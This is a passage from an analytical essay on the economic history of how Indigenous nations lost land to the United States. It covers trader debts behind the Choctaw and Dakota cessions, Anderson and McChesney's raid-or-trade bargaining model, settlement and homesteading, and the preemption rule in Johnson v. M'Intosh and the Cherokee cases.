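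The 95 percent figure makes the bargain look slightly worse than it was, because it leaves out the permanent payment of $3,000 a year. At 6 percent interest, that payment was worth about $50,000, so the creditors' share of the total price was a little under half. But the total, about $100,000, was still low. Dearborn suggested in 1804 that a fair price for land would be fifty times the value of the skins the Choctaws took from it each year. By that rule, $100,000 was fair only if they took $2,000 worth of skins a year from an area larger than Connecticut.

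### The Dakota treaties of 1851

After 1822, private traders no longer had to compete with a government store selling at cost. By 1851, traders had recorded almost half a million dollars in debts owed by the Dakota, in what is now Minnesota. The fur trade was declining there too, and Why Treaties Matter's *1851 Dakota Land Cession Treaties* says that the traders engineered the sale of Dakota land to collect these debts. One of them, Henry Sibley, was also the territory's delegate to Congress. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Treaty of Mendota, 1851*, Sibley helped the governor, Alexander Ramsey, press for a treaty and rallied the other traders behind it.

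The Sisseton and Wahpeton bands signed a treaty at Traverse des Sioux in July, and two other Dakota bands signed one at Mendota in August. *Why Treaties Matter* gives the promised price as $3.75 million, an estimated 12 cents an acre. That total looks too high, because the first treaty promised $1,665,000 and the Minnesota Historical Society's *What's in a Treaty?* describes the payments in the second as smaller, so the two together must have come to less than $3.33 million. The figure may be a misprint for $3.075 million. The encyclopedia MNopedia, in *Treaty of Traverse des Sioux, 1851*, gives 24 million acres for both treaties, which would make the price about 13 cents an acre.

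The Nicollet County Historical Society's *1851 Treaty of Traverse des Sioux* follows the money from the first treaty:

| Use of the $1,665,000 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the government, which owed the Dakota interest on it | $1,360,000 | 82% |
| Traders | $210,000 | 13% |
| Chiefs | about $65,000 | 4% |
| Farms, schools, mills and blacksmith shops | $30,000 | 2% |

Traders took more than two-thirds of what the government initially paid out. Sibley alone received over $66,000, about as much as all the chiefs combined.

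The traders got this money through a separate document, later known as the traders' paper. Sisseton and Wahpeton leaders signed it straight after the treaty, committing their bands to pay a list of individuals as soon as the government's money arrived. Some of the leaders later said it was a trick. According to MNopedia, nobody had read it aloud or translated it. Mazasha (Red Iron), one of the leaders, protested when he realized what he had signed, but the government paid the traders anyway.

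Some of the debts were probably real. Wambditanka, a Dakota leader whose recollections appear in the Minnesota Historical Society's *The Traders' Paper*, considered many traders honest and kind. But he said in 1894 that only the traders had kept books, so the Dakota "could not deny their accounts".

The government was supposed to pay 5 percent interest on the money it kept, or $68,000 a year, for fifty years, and never hand over the principal. The deal was less bad than it sounds, because fifty years of payments, discounted at the same rate, would have been worth about $1.24 million. But the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota Treaties* recounts that Congress cancelled the treaties after the Dakota fought the United States in 1862. By then about ten years of interest had fallen due, or $680,000 out of $3.4 million, and only $40,000 of each year's payment was meant to be cash. Opiyahedaya,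 a Dakota speaker at Traverse des Sioux, had predicted that the money "will all go to the white men who trade with us".

### Did the debts cause the cessions?

The clearest sign that debt could change a nation's decision about selling land comes from the Chickasaws, the Choctaws' northern neighbours. According to Chickasaw.tv's *A deal struck with the federal government in order to pay $20,000*, two Chickasaw leaders told American officials in 1805 that they had no land to sell. The American agent then brought up the more than $20,000 that Chickasaws owed to trading companies. That July the nation ceded 2.25 million acres, and the government paid off $20,000 of the debt.

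In the Choctaw case, too, the debt seems to have come before American demand for the land. In May 1803 Jefferson noted that the Choctaws were offering land near the Tombigbee to pay Panton, Leslie, and that he would rather have land farther west. The Treaty of Mount Dexter ceded the Tombigbee land, and he was so dissatisfied that he kept the treaty from the Senate until 1808. If the government had merely wanted an excuse to take land, it would probably have chosen land it wanted more.

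Settlers had not overrun the Dakota before the treaties. Minnesota Territory had fewer than 6,100 non-Indigenous residents in 1850, while Ramsey and his fellow negotiator thought the treaties would affect 8,000 Dakota. Land speculators wanted settlers to come, and traders wanted to be paid.

The Dakota faced other pressures besides debt. Game was scarce by 1850, and some of them saw a sale as a way to survive. The Nicollet County Historical Society writes that the government threatened them with military force. Older Dakota also remembered the Black Hawk War of 1832, in which American troops crushed a band of Sauks and their allies. Wikipedia's *Treaty of Traverse des Sioux* reports that they thought the war limited their choices. Without the debts, the Dakota would probably still have faced a demand for their land within a few years, but they might have kept the $210,000.

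The Choctaws' later history is another reason not to give debt too much weight. In 1830 they signed the treaty that led to their removal, and Access Genealogy finds that American officials did not use debt as leverage to get it. The nations of the Ohio country had given up most of their land after a military defeat, not to settle debts to traders.

Debt could affect when a nation sold land, which land it gave up and who received the money, but it worked best on a nation that had no other power to turn to. While Spain still competed for the friendship of the southeastern nations, they ran up debts to Panton, Leslie, but the firm encouraged them to keep their land. In his letter to Harrison, Jefferson urged haste because French troops were about to occupy New Orleans. He expected the nations to "stiffen against cessions" as soon as they could hope for French protection, even though they would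 owe as much as before.

### Why an ordinary loan does not end this way

In an ordinary mortgage, the borrower pledges a particular property in advance. If the borrower stops paying, a court can check the account and have that property sold to the highest bidder, without taking anything from the neighbours. The borrower keeps any money left over after the debt is repaid.

The Choctaws and Dakota had pledged no land to their traders. No independent court examined the traders' books, and only one buyer could legally bid for the land. Most importantly, each nation as a whole was held responsible for the debts of individual members. If creditors could have claimed only the debtor's own property, Forbes could have pursued Ben James for skins, horses and cash, but not for four million acres of common land.

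A rule like that helps only if a nation can make creditors respect it, and that depended partly on who held the money. When southeastern nations received cash for land, some people spent it on other things, and Panton, Leslie could not immediately recover everything it was owed. The Dakota had less opportunity to do this because the government held their money and paid the traders first. They also could not easily walk away from the treaty. After they signed, the Senate struck out the reservations where they were to live, and Congress would not release any money until they accepted the change.

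Governments that can protect their territory have more freedom to refuse a creditor. In 1842 the state of Mississippi, which by then included much of the land ceded at Mount Dexter, refused to repay $5 million in bonds. It never paid the bondholders and lost no land as a result.

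## When settlers bought land and when they took it by force

A nation that refused to sell land risked having soldiers or settlers take it by force. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) modeled land sales under this threat. In their model, each side compares the offered price with what it expects to get from fighting. The likely result of a battle therefore limits what settlers will pay and what the nation will accept, even if no battle takes place.

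The reasoning comes from another economist, John Umbeck, who studied the California gold rush. Thousands of armed miners worked there without officials to keep order, yet they seldom fought each other. The legal scholar Eric Kades recounts Umbeck's explanation in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000). Guns made the miners about equally dangerous, and nobody had reason to accept less than they could expect to win by force, so they agreed on rules that gave each miner a claim of roughly equal value. Anderson and McChesney applied this reasoning to two groups whose relative strength was changing.

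### A simplified version with invented numbers

Suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to settlers and 40 to the nation that lives on it. If they fight, the winner gets the land, and each side loses 10 from the fighting.

At even odds, settlers expect a war to bring them 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. Buying the land would leave them with 100 minus the price, so they prefer buying at any price below 60. The nation expects 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 10 from a war, so it prefers selling at any price above 10. Any price from 10 to 60 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as they would expect to be from fighting.

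Now suppose the settlers' chance of winning rises to 90 percent. They expect 80 from a war and will pay at most 20. The nation expects 0.1 × 40 − 10 = −6, so it would lose less by handing over the land for nothing than by defending it. If p is the settlers' chance of winning, the limits are:

Settlers' highest price = 100(1 − p) + 10

Nation's lowest price = 40(1 − p) − 10

| | Nation's lowest price | Settlers' highest price | Halfway between |
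|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side can use force | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Even odds | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Settlers have a 90 percent chance | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The two sides can agree on a sale in every row, so a historian who only counted sales would miss the collapse in price. In the first row, the nation has a full right to withdraw and would never take less than 40. Once settlers can attack, it might sell for 15, even if each side is equally likely to win a fight. That sale would leave the nation better off than fighting, but worse off than if the settlers had left it alone.

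### When the two sides fight

In the example, a war wastes 20. If both sides agree on the odds of winning, they can therefore always find a price that leaves both better off than fighting. War becomes likely when they disagree. If settlers put their chances at 90 percent and the nation puts its own at 80 percent, settlers will pay at most 20 and the nation will want at least 22, so no price will satisfy both.

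Because the land is worth so much more to the settlers, a sale becomes impossible only when the two sides disagree widely about who would win a war. If the settlers are 90 percent confident of winning, the nation must put its own chances above 75 percent. Kades thinks fighting usually corrected such mistakes quickly, and that one or two defeats were enough to convince the nations of a region that further war was not worth the losses.

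War also becomes more likely if someone else pays for it. Suppose distant taxpayers cover the settlers' entire cost of fighting. If the settlers have a 90 percent chance of winning, the most they will pay for the land falls from 20 to 10. They may still buy it, but a smaller disagreement about the odds is now enough to prevent a sale, because the nation only has to think its own chances of winning are better than even.

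Benson's (2006) restatement of the model in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains* includes the costs of negotiating. If settlers can gain at most 10 by buying instead of fighting, they will not negotiate if doing so costs them 12. Benson also uses the model to explain wars between Indigenous nations on the Plains. Some nations got horses before their neighbours, which made fighting easier for them.

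### Treaties, battles and the standing army

Early American leaders had good reason to think that war would cost more than buying the land. In King Philip's War, which ended in 1676, Indigenous forces damaged or destroyed more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of the colony's adult men died. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 that the government could gain nothing by war except land, which it could buy for less. The nations north of the Ohio River crushed the army expeditions sent against them in 1790 and 1791.

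Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles in each decade. According to a summary of their results by the journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the army grew during the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply while treaty-making ended. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, another summary, dates the end of the more peaceful period to about 1830.

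Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the standing army that the United States created during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had a reason to bargain peacefully. Afterwards, they could lobby the federal government to send troops at other people's expense. Officers needed battles to win promotion, and after the Civil War, military leaders could cite the "Indian problem" when they asked for a large force.

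The incentives plausibly mattered, but the counts of battles and treaties cannot show how much. After 1871 Congress acquired land without treaties, so comparing battles with treaties beyond that date exaggerates the change. The frontier also reached the Great Plains at about the time the army grew. Anderson and McChesney note that the mobile nations there, which had less centralized leadership, were harder to negotiate with.

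The government was already using a federal army before the 1840s. Federal troops had won at Fallen Timbers in 1794 and marched the Cherokees west in 1838. The change was largely in the army's size. Americans had long doubted the need for a large standing army, the historian Robert Wooster writes, but after the Civil War the government kept about 25,000 soldiers, a third of them in the military division that covered much of the Plains.

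### Between raid and trade

Kades agrees with Anderson and McChesney that the prospect of war limited the price of land, but he rejects a sharp division between raiding and trading. Like Banner, he describes a continuum. His runs from ordinary hard bargaining through bribery and fraud to open threats. He argues that American officials chose whichever method got the land most cheaply.

In the numerical example at even odds, a buyer who pays 10 instead of 60 saves half of what the land is worth to settlers. Any price in this range is consistent with the model, so skill and deception could greatly affect the price. American negotiators had far more practice than chiefs did. Lewis Cass negotiated 22 treaties between 1814 and 1832, and William Henry Harrison negotiated 13 between 1803 and 1815, while a leading chief might take part in two or three major ones in a lifetime.

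Some threats were bluffs. In 1786 American negotiators told the Shawnees that refusing their terms would mean war and the destruction of their women and children. The secretary of war later admitted that the country had been "utterly unable" to fight that war with any prospect of success. Other threats were more credible. In 1809 the Miamis said they would sell only at the price Americans charged each other for land, and Harrison answered that he would "extinguish the council fire" unless they agreed to the substance of his terms. In negotiations in 1820, Andrew Jackson threatened to destroy the Choctaw nation.

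Threats like these fit fairly easily into Anderson and McChesney's model because they change what a nation expects from a war. Kades makes a more important addition when he argues that settlement could also change the model's other numbers, by making land less useful to the nation and leaving fewer people to defend it.

### Game and disease

Settlers reduced the number of wild animals by clearing the forest, hunting, and keeping cattle and hogs that competed with deer for food. Massachusetts introduced a closed season for deer in 1694 and banned deer hunting for three years from 1718. In 1801 Harrison reported that Kentuckians were crossing the Ohio River every autumn to hunt on Indigenous land, and that each destroyed more game than five Indigenous hunters.

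A nation that could no longer hunt on its land had less reason to keep it. Kades compares this to a factory whose smoke ruins the crops on a neighbouring farm. The factory's owner wants the farm and would pay up to $200,000 for it. Before the smoke, the farmer would have refused anything under $100,000, but now would accept $50,000. The farmer could sue the factory and recover the loss, but an Indigenous nation had no such remedy when neighbouring settlers drove away its deer.

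General Philip Schuyler told Congress in 1783 that it could avoid an expensive war by waiting. He expected game to become scarce as settlements approached, and Indigenous nations would then retreat and dispose of their land. Washington agreed and predicted that they would be "as ready to sell, as we are to buy". In 1785 Timothy Pickering advised against hurrying to buy land, since hunters would place little value on it once the game was gone.

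Kades probably overstates the importance of game for nations that lived mainly by farming, such as the Choctaws. A French traveller in 1669 reported six square miles of cornfields around each Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) village. Losing deer would have reduced the value of these nations' outlying hunting grounds but not of their fields. This may help explain why nations often sold hunting land first.

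Disease also affected whether settlers bought land or took it, by reducing the number of people who could defend it. Kades cites an estimate that New England's Indigenous population fell from 70,000 in 1600 to fewer than 12,000 by 1675. Settlers could benefit from this decline without intending it. In 1793 the United States had to cancel a negotiation with the nations on the Wabash River because smallpox had killed many of their principal chiefs. Some recent scholars think historians have overestimated the effect of European diseases, as Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) note in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*. If these scholars are right, more of the decline in the nations' bargaining power had other causes than historians have thought.

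### Squatters, homesteaders and railways

Many settlers moved onto land illegally, without buying it or waiting for an army. If this led to a war, others bore much of the cost. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that a few intruders' settlements could cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He preferred to send soldiers against the intruders. So the incentive that Anderson and McChesney associate with the standing army already existed, in a weaker form, fifty years earlier.

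The government sometimes tried to stop squatters. Washington ordered General Josiah Harmar to remove settlers from land that treaties guaranteed to Indigenous nations. Harmar evicted them, but others kept coming, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*. An 1807 law allowed the army to remove squatters, but officials rarely used it.

Part of the reason for squatting was the price of legal land. In 1820 the smallest tract a buyer could get at a federal auction was 80 acres, at a minimum of $1.25 an acre in cash. That came to $100, or about a hundred days' wages for a farm labourer in Massachusetts. As squatters became more numerous they gained political influence, and from 1830 Congress passed a series of laws that gave them the first right to buy up to 160 acres of public land at the minimum price. It made this right permanent in 1841. (Lawyers call this "preemption",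 a word they also use for a government's claim to be the only lawful buyer of Indigenous land.)

The Homestead Act of 1862 went further and gave settlers free land if they lived on it and farmed it for five years. Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, explains this as a cheap form of defence, in which settlers served as a rough militia on land that the United States claimed but could not easily hold, and the government paid them in land instead of wages. This would explain why the government used a policy that looks wasteful, since it led people to rush to claim land before it was worth farming. According to Carlos and colleagues, Allen also argues that after the Civil War the government steered homesteaders towards places where Indigenous nations were strong and had not yet ceded their territory.

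Kades adds that settlers were more useful to the government when they arrived together, because they could defend each other and thinned the game faster. Few people wanted to go first, and thousands of families could not easily agree on a destination. The government showed them where everyone else was going by surveying and selling land in one region at a time.

Railway companies also received land under the Pacific Railroad Act, passed in the same year as the Homestead Act. It granted them alternate sections along a route that crossed territory Indigenous nations had not ceded. Congress knew this, and the act committed the United States to "extinguish as rapidly as may be the Indian Titles" to the land the railway needed. When the line was finished in 1869, part of its route in Nevada still ran through unceded land. Allen (2019) argues in *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving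 Away an Empire* that the government used railways and settlers together to turn a weak claim to the West into real ownership.

But defence cannot explain most homesteading. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, counted 1,271,372 homesteads in sixteen western states and found that settlers claimed 63 percent of them after 1895, when no Indigenous nation posed a serious military threat. They suggest that the government now wanted protection against lawsuits. It had taken a great deal of land by dubious means, and courts might later rule against it. Doubts about ownership lowered the land's value, so few people would pay $1.25 an acre for it, but homesteaders would take it for free. Once families were living there, a nation that won in court could expect money but was unlikely to get its land back.

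Allen and Leonard find that late homesteading happened mainly where the legal threat was greatest, as their explanation predicts, but it is harder to show that officials planned this pattern.

### Settler density and treaty language

Carlos and colleagues tested whether settlement near Indigenous land made a cession more likely. They studied 1,855 counties, using modern boundaries, in which an Indigenous nation first ceded land between 1790 and 1871. For each decade they recorded how many settlers lived in the county and how many lived in its most densely settled neighbour. They then estimated a model of this form:

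chance of cession = baseline chance × e^(xβ)

Here x contains the settler density in the county, the settler density in its neighbour and the county's area, and β measures how strongly each raises or lowers the chance. The model includes the county's own density because the apparent effect of nearby settlers might otherwise come from squatters already on the land.

| | Counties with a first cession, cumulative | Settlers per square mile in the densest neighbouring county, average |
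|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 1820 | 50% | 3.6 |
| 1840 | 74% | 10.3 |
| 1860 | 92% | 25.0 |

They found that a cession was more likely when a neighbouring county had even a low density of settlers. Settlers may have helped bring about cessions by thinning game, squatting or lobbying Congress. But they may also have settled near land because they expected the government to open it soon.

The standing army can also explain only part of the land transfer. In about three-quarters of these counties, the first cession had taken place by 1840, before the Mexican War. The share of land ceded by then was lower, since western counties are larger and a first cession might cover only part of a county. Still, much of the transfer took place in the decades when treaties outnumbered battles.

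More settlers nearby could in principle have helped the nations by raising the price of what they had to sell. To check this, Carlos and colleagues use research on how treaties changed. For *US Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling digitized almost 600 treaties and later land agreements. He used a statistical method that looks for the main difference in their wording and places them on a scale. Words such as "peace" and "friendship" were typical at one end, and "relinquish" and "reservation" at the other, which Spirling calls harsh.

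The treaties became harsher over the nineteenth century. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, dates the crucial change to the 1820s and finds that the end of formal treaty-making in 1871 had little effect. He concludes that the growing economic and military power of the United States mattered more than which branch of government negotiated. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains similarly describes a buyer's market developing after 1812, as the population balance shifted towards the settlers.

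The wording of treaties is an imperfect measure of the bargain. Many early treaties were mainly about ending wars, so they would mention peace more often than later treaties about land, even if the price of land had stayed the same. A test using prices would be closer to Anderson and McChesney's model. Wood (1992) ran such a test in a master's thesis, *The elasticity of force*, and concluded that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

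The dates fit the model reasonably well. Treaty terms worsened for the nations in the 1820s as their chances of winning a war fell. Fighting became more common than treaties later, after the army had made war less of a burden on settlers. However, a model with this many adjustable parts could also have fitted a different order of events.

### The California treaties of 1851

In 1851 more than a hundred Indigenous nations in California signed 18 treaties with the United States. They gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept about 8.5 million, along with other rights and resources. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them hidden, and the nations lost their land without compensation.

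John Weller, a senator from California, said in 1852 that some of the reservations contained gold. Miners would move in as soon as they could earn more there than elsewhere, he said, and "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". Weller had a reason to exaggerate the government's helplessness, since the people he represented would gain from the treaties' rejection, but he was probably right about the miners. They had kept the peace among themselves because they could do each other equal harm, and few of California's Indigenous nations could do them as much.

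The simple model assumes that the buyer pays the agreed price and leaves the rest of the land alone. California's nations received nothing after agreeing to a price. Elsewhere, Carlos and colleagues find counties where the government made as many as five separate land transactions, and they attribute many of the repeat transactions to broken American promises. A nation that expected broken promises would have had less reason to accept even a good offer. If it thought the settlers would soon return for the rest of its land, it might sensibly choose to fight while it was still strong.

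### What the model leaves out

The model treats each nation as a single seller, but American officials often bargained with whoever would sign. In 1804 the Delawares and the Piankashaws both claimed land in what is now southwestern Indiana, and neither wanted to give it up. Harrison got the Delawares to agree first, and the Piankashaws signed less than two weeks later, afraid of losing the payments as well as the land. Bribes worked similarly within a nation, because a chief could be paid to agree to a sale that left everyone else worse off.

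It also leaves out moral restraint. Felix Cohen, who founded the academic study of American Indian law, thought it significant that the United States kept buying land after its population east of the Mississippi had grown to at least twenty times that of the Indigenous nations there. Kades replies that war would still have been expensive, and that Americans would have been more brutal if brutality had cost less. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, since the government would usually have bought land under either one.

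One of Kades's examples counts slightly against his argument. Jefferson told Harrison he had heard that only one Peoria man was still alive, and that the government should support him comfortably for life in return for a deed to a large part of central Illinois. One man could not have fought a war, so Jefferson may have suggested this because he felt he owed the man something, or only because he wanted a clean title.

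The model leaves out racial ideology too, although it influenced what Americans were willing to consider. Washington compared Indigenous people to wolves in the same letter in which he recommended buying their land. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes settlers who did not regard killing Indigenous people as a crime. In the numerical example, settlers count only their own losses from a war, and the model does not explain why they ignore the nation's losses. It also assumes that settlers had to own the land to use it. Carlos and colleagues raise the possibility that white farmers might have rented land from the nations if the nations' property rights had been secure.

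## The government as the only lawful buyer

In 1800 an Indigenous nation could lawfully sell land only to the United States government. Settlers and speculators might have offered more, but American law treated any deed they got from a nation as worthless. This rule, known as preemption, gave the government a monopsony in land and, unlike an army, cost almost nothing to maintain.

### Agreements not to compete

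The rule had two parts. The first was the discovery doctrine, an understanding among European powers that whichever of them discovered a region could keep the others from acquiring land there. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh* (1823) that they adopted it to avoid fighting each other over the same territory. The second was each government's policy towards its own subjects. Britain and its colonies barred theirs from buying land directly from Indigenous nations.

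Kades points out that a power could adopt either the discovery doctrine or the ban on private purchases without the other, though many writers treat the ban as part of the doctrine. French officials in Illinois seem to have let some settlers buy land from the nations there. British law officers advised that the king's subjects could acquire land from rulers in India without a royal grant, but Britain chose to ban private purchases in North America.

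The agreement among the powers could apply to land that none of them occupied. In 1763 Britain gave up its claims west of the Mississippi, where it did not have "a foot of land". Marshall wrote that France would have treated any later British attempt to buy land there as an invasion. The United States bought Louisiana from France in 1803, when Indigenous nations still occupied almost all of it. Much of what the United States paid for was therefore the right to be the only buyer of their land.

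The powers disputed boundaries and often ignored the doctrine when it did not suit them. The doctrine also did not stop them from competing for furs or allies, so the Choctaws could bargain with France and England at the same time.

Massachusetts apparently banned private purchases in 1634, and almost every other colony did the same once it began buying much land. Later Massachusetts laws punished even an attempted purchase with a fine of twice the land's value or six months in prison. After Britain defeated France, George III's *Royal Proclamation of 1763* extended the ban across his mainland colonies, citing "great Frauds and Abuses" by private buyers. A nation that wanted to sell now had to do so at a public meeting, where the governor would buy the land in the king's name.

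The same passage of the proclamation declared trade with the nations "free and open to all our Subjects", provided they took out a licence, which was free. Hunters could therefore look for the best offer for their skins among British traders, while a nation that wanted to sell land had to accept the Crown's offer or keep the land.

The new United States kept this arrangement. Congress's *Indian Trade and Intercourse Act of 1790*, often called the Non-Intercourse Act, required a public federal treaty for purchases by states as well as private buyers, which gave one government control over all purchases. The *Indian Trade and Intercourse Act of 1793*, which replaced it, also made unauthorized purchases a crime.

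### Johnson v. M'Intosh

In 1773 William Murray, an agent for a group of investors called the Illinois Company, bought two large tracts from the Kaskaskia, Peoria and Cahokia nations. British officials had warned him that private purchases were illegal. Two years later the related Wabash Company bought two more tracts from the Piankashaws, on either side of the Wabash River. The companies hoped a government would eventually approve their deeds, and the American Revolution created new governments they could ask.

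The Illinois and Wabash land companies merged in 1779 and lobbied Congress for more than thirty years. They offered to give the United States between a quarter and three-quarters of the land they claimed if it would recognize their title to the rest. Congress refused, and between 1803 and 1809 the United States itself bought the land from Indigenous nations.

Thomas Johnson, a Wabash Company investor and former Supreme Court justice, died in 1819. His son and grandson inherited his claim and sued William McIntosh, who had bought land from the federal government. Kades mapped the claims and found that they did not overlap, though in the usual account, such as the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, both sides had bought the same land. McIntosh disputed none of the alleged facts and consented to an appeal even though he had won in the lower court. The two sides apparently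 staged the case to find out whether a private purchase from an Indigenous nation was valid.

The Supreme Court unanimously held that American courts could not recognize such a title. Marshall wrote that the nations were "rightful occupants of the soil", with a legal claim to keep it and use it as they chose. This right of occupancy is called Indian title. But the nations could transfer full ownership only to the government, which alone could end Indian title, by purchase or conquest. The government could grant land still under Indian title to someone else, who could take possession only after that title ended.

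Marshall relied mainly on established practice. The Crown had granted whole colonies while Indigenous people lived there, and almost every land title in those colonies depended on its grants. He called it "extravagant" to treat the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest, but said a court could not question the principle once most of the community's property depended on it. "Conquest gives a title which the courts of the conqueror cannot deny," he wrote. He also found "some excuse, if not justification" for the Europeans in the character of the Indigenous people, whom he described as "fierce savages".

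In another argument, he treated the nations more like governments. He reasoned that someone who bought land from the Piankashaws held it under Piankashaw law, so the Piankashaws could cancel the sale and American courts could not intervene. In his view, the nations showed that they did not consider the earlier sales binding when they ceded the land to the United States without setting aside the companies' tracts.

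As a result, some of the nations were paid twice for the same land. Kades calls them the real winners of the case, although the rule was bad for nearly every nation that sold land afterwards.

### Why the buyers needed a rule

Kades explains the value of this rule to Americans with an example of two buyers and two one-acre tracts. The land costs 2 cents an acre if the buyers agree not to bid against each other and a dollar an acre if they compete. Either way, they can resell it to settlers for $3 an acre.

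If both keep the agreement, each gets one acre and makes 298 cents. If both compete, each still gets one acre but makes only 200. If one competes while the other keeps the agreement, the competitor gets both acres and makes 200 cents on each, while the other gets nothing.

| One buyer's profit, in cents | If the other keeps the agreement | If the other competes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agreement | 298 | 0 |
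| Competes | 400 | 200 |

Each buyer earns more by competing, whatever the other does. So both compete and make 200 cents each, although they could have made 298 each by cooperating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off. The money the buyers lose by competing goes to the Indigenous sellers, who receive $2 for the two acres instead of 4 cents.

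The temptation to compete might be even greater than this, because a buyer who bid 3 cents an acre while his partner was still offering 2 might win both acres and make 594 cents. But private buyers might not have been able to resell land for $3 an acre without government surveys, courts and soldiers. The example is therefore more useful for showing why buyers wanted a rule than for estimating how much the rule cost the nations.

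The government could stop private purchases without watching the frontier, by having its courts reject the deeds. This worked on speculators because they needed a title they could resell, but it did little to stop squatters, who only needed the land. Kades found no record of private purchases from Indigenous nations after 1823.

Marshall's opinion did not discuss prices, and Kades accepts that judges can adopt an efficient custom without noticing why it is efficient. The government's dealings with the land companies are better evidence of what it wanted. The companies argued that the United States could avoid paying the nations again by recognizing their deeds. A congressional committee was persuaded in 1788, but Congress did not act. In 1811 another committee answered that even if the deeds would make the land cheaper, accepting them "would encroach upon the great system of policy" governing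 relations with the nations. Congress was willing to give up a saving on these tracts to protect the rule, though it may have wanted to keep the peace as well as keep land cheap.

### One buyer and one seller

A single buyer cannot dictate the price to a single seller who can refuse to sell. Kades compares the resulting bargain to a rescue at sea. A damaged ship is carrying $1 million in gold, and the only other ship nearby can save it at a cost of $10,000. Both sides would gain from a deal at any price between those figures, so the price depends on how well each side bargains.

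In the earlier example, a tract was worth 100 to settlers and 40 to the nation living on it. Competing buyers would push the price towards 100, but a single buyer might pay as little as 40, even without threatening force. Preemption therefore removed the competition that would have raised the price, though it did not guarantee the government a low one.

The government also had advantages in bargaining. It could wait to buy until settlers had thinned the game. It also often had more than one possible seller, because several nations used the same land or disputed its ownership. In 1803 Harrison acquired 8.9 million acres in Illinois, mainly from the Kaskaskias, a band the United States had counted at only 30 people in 1796. Neighbouring nations disputed their right to sell so much. Because the Kaskaskias had powerful enemies, Harrison could offer them American protection as part of the price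 and pay less money.

A nation that refused to join in such a sale risked getting less for its land later, as the Piankashaws feared in 1804. Officials took advantage of these divisions. In 1789 Arthur St. Clair, the governor of the Northwest Territory, negotiated separately with the Haudenosaunee and the Great Lakes nations because he did not want to lessen the jealousy between them.

The United States could also pay officials to study the nations and keep records of what each negotiator had learned for the next. Kades attributes much of the government's advantage to this division of labour. American officials could find out about a nation's warriors, ammunition and quarrels, which made it hard for the nation to bluff. They could also bribe a chief without the rest of the nation knowing. Andrew Jackson thought secrecy was necessary because a chief known to have taken money would lose his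 influence.

The ship owners in Kades's example can both walk away, but Indigenous nations could not always do so safely. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, maintained that they could choose whether to sell, but in 1790 he gave "their refusing to treat with the United States when invited thereto" as one reason for an expedition against the Wabash nations. James Gadsden, an American negotiator, admitted that the Seminoles would never have agreed to their 1823 treaty if they had not expected the government to use force.

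### What the nations said in 1793

In August 1793, nations resisting settlement in the Ohio country rejected preemption in a reply to American commissioners. They had heard that Britain had passed its exclusive right to buy their land to the United States in the treaty ending the Revolutionary War. They answered that they had never given Britain such a right, and that any agreement among white people about who could buy land was "an affair which concerns you [the Americans] and him [the king], and not us". They considered themselves free to sell to anyone they pleased.

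Kades compares the nations to a customer who must pay more because two manufacturers have agreed to fix prices, though the customer never consented to the agreement. The nations could offer their land to anyone, but this helped them little while Britain respected its treaty and American courts refused to recognize private deeds. In 1794 the nations lost the Battle of Fallen Timbers, and with it most of their power to refuse the government's terms.

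### Did the rule prevent fraud?

Defenders of preemption usually say, as George III did, that it protected the nations from dishonest buyers. It could also spare courts from sorting out overlapping deeds. The Wabash Company's purchase supports this defence. Some Piankashaws had not agreed to the sale, and another nation, the Weas, may have had a claim to part of the land. When the United States bought the northern tract in 1809, it paid five other nations and gave the Piankashaws nothing. If it paid the rightful owners, the company had bought this tract from people who did not own it.

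But Kades argues that the government could have prevented fraud without being the only buyer. It could have required private buyers to negotiate at federal posts, register their deeds and prove that a sale was fair. Or it could have acted as the nations' auctioneer. When a nation decided to sell, officials would have checked for competing claims, taken bids, deducted their expenses and given the nation the rest.

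This idea was plausible because the government already auctioned land. In 1816 President James Madison put public land at Kaskaskia up for auction, after the United States had acquired it from the nations. Officials could have cheated in an auction held on the nations' behalf, but Harrison's treaties show that they could also cheat as buyers.

Preemption was also meant to keep settlers out of places where they might start a war. Marshall wrote that when the king issued his proclamation, the nations were "too powerful and brave not to be dreaded." The risk of war is a good reason for the government to decide when and where settlers could buy land, but not for the nations to receive so little of what settlers paid.

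### The Cherokee cases

After 1823, Indigenous nations still had the right to refuse to sell their land. The Cherokees tested that right when Georgia tried to abolish their government and divide their country among its counties. They asked the Supreme Court to stop the state from enforcing its laws there.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Marshall accepted that the Cherokees were a distinct political society capable of governing itself, and wrote that the nations had an "unquestionable" right to their land until they gave it up by "a voluntary cession to our government". But he held that the Cherokees could not sue in the Supreme Court to protect that right. The Constitution let foreign states sue there, and he thought the nations were better described as "domestic dependent nations", whose relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. Justice Henry Baldwin,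 who agreed that the Court should dismiss the case, feared that "countless tribes" would otherwise rush to the federal courts.

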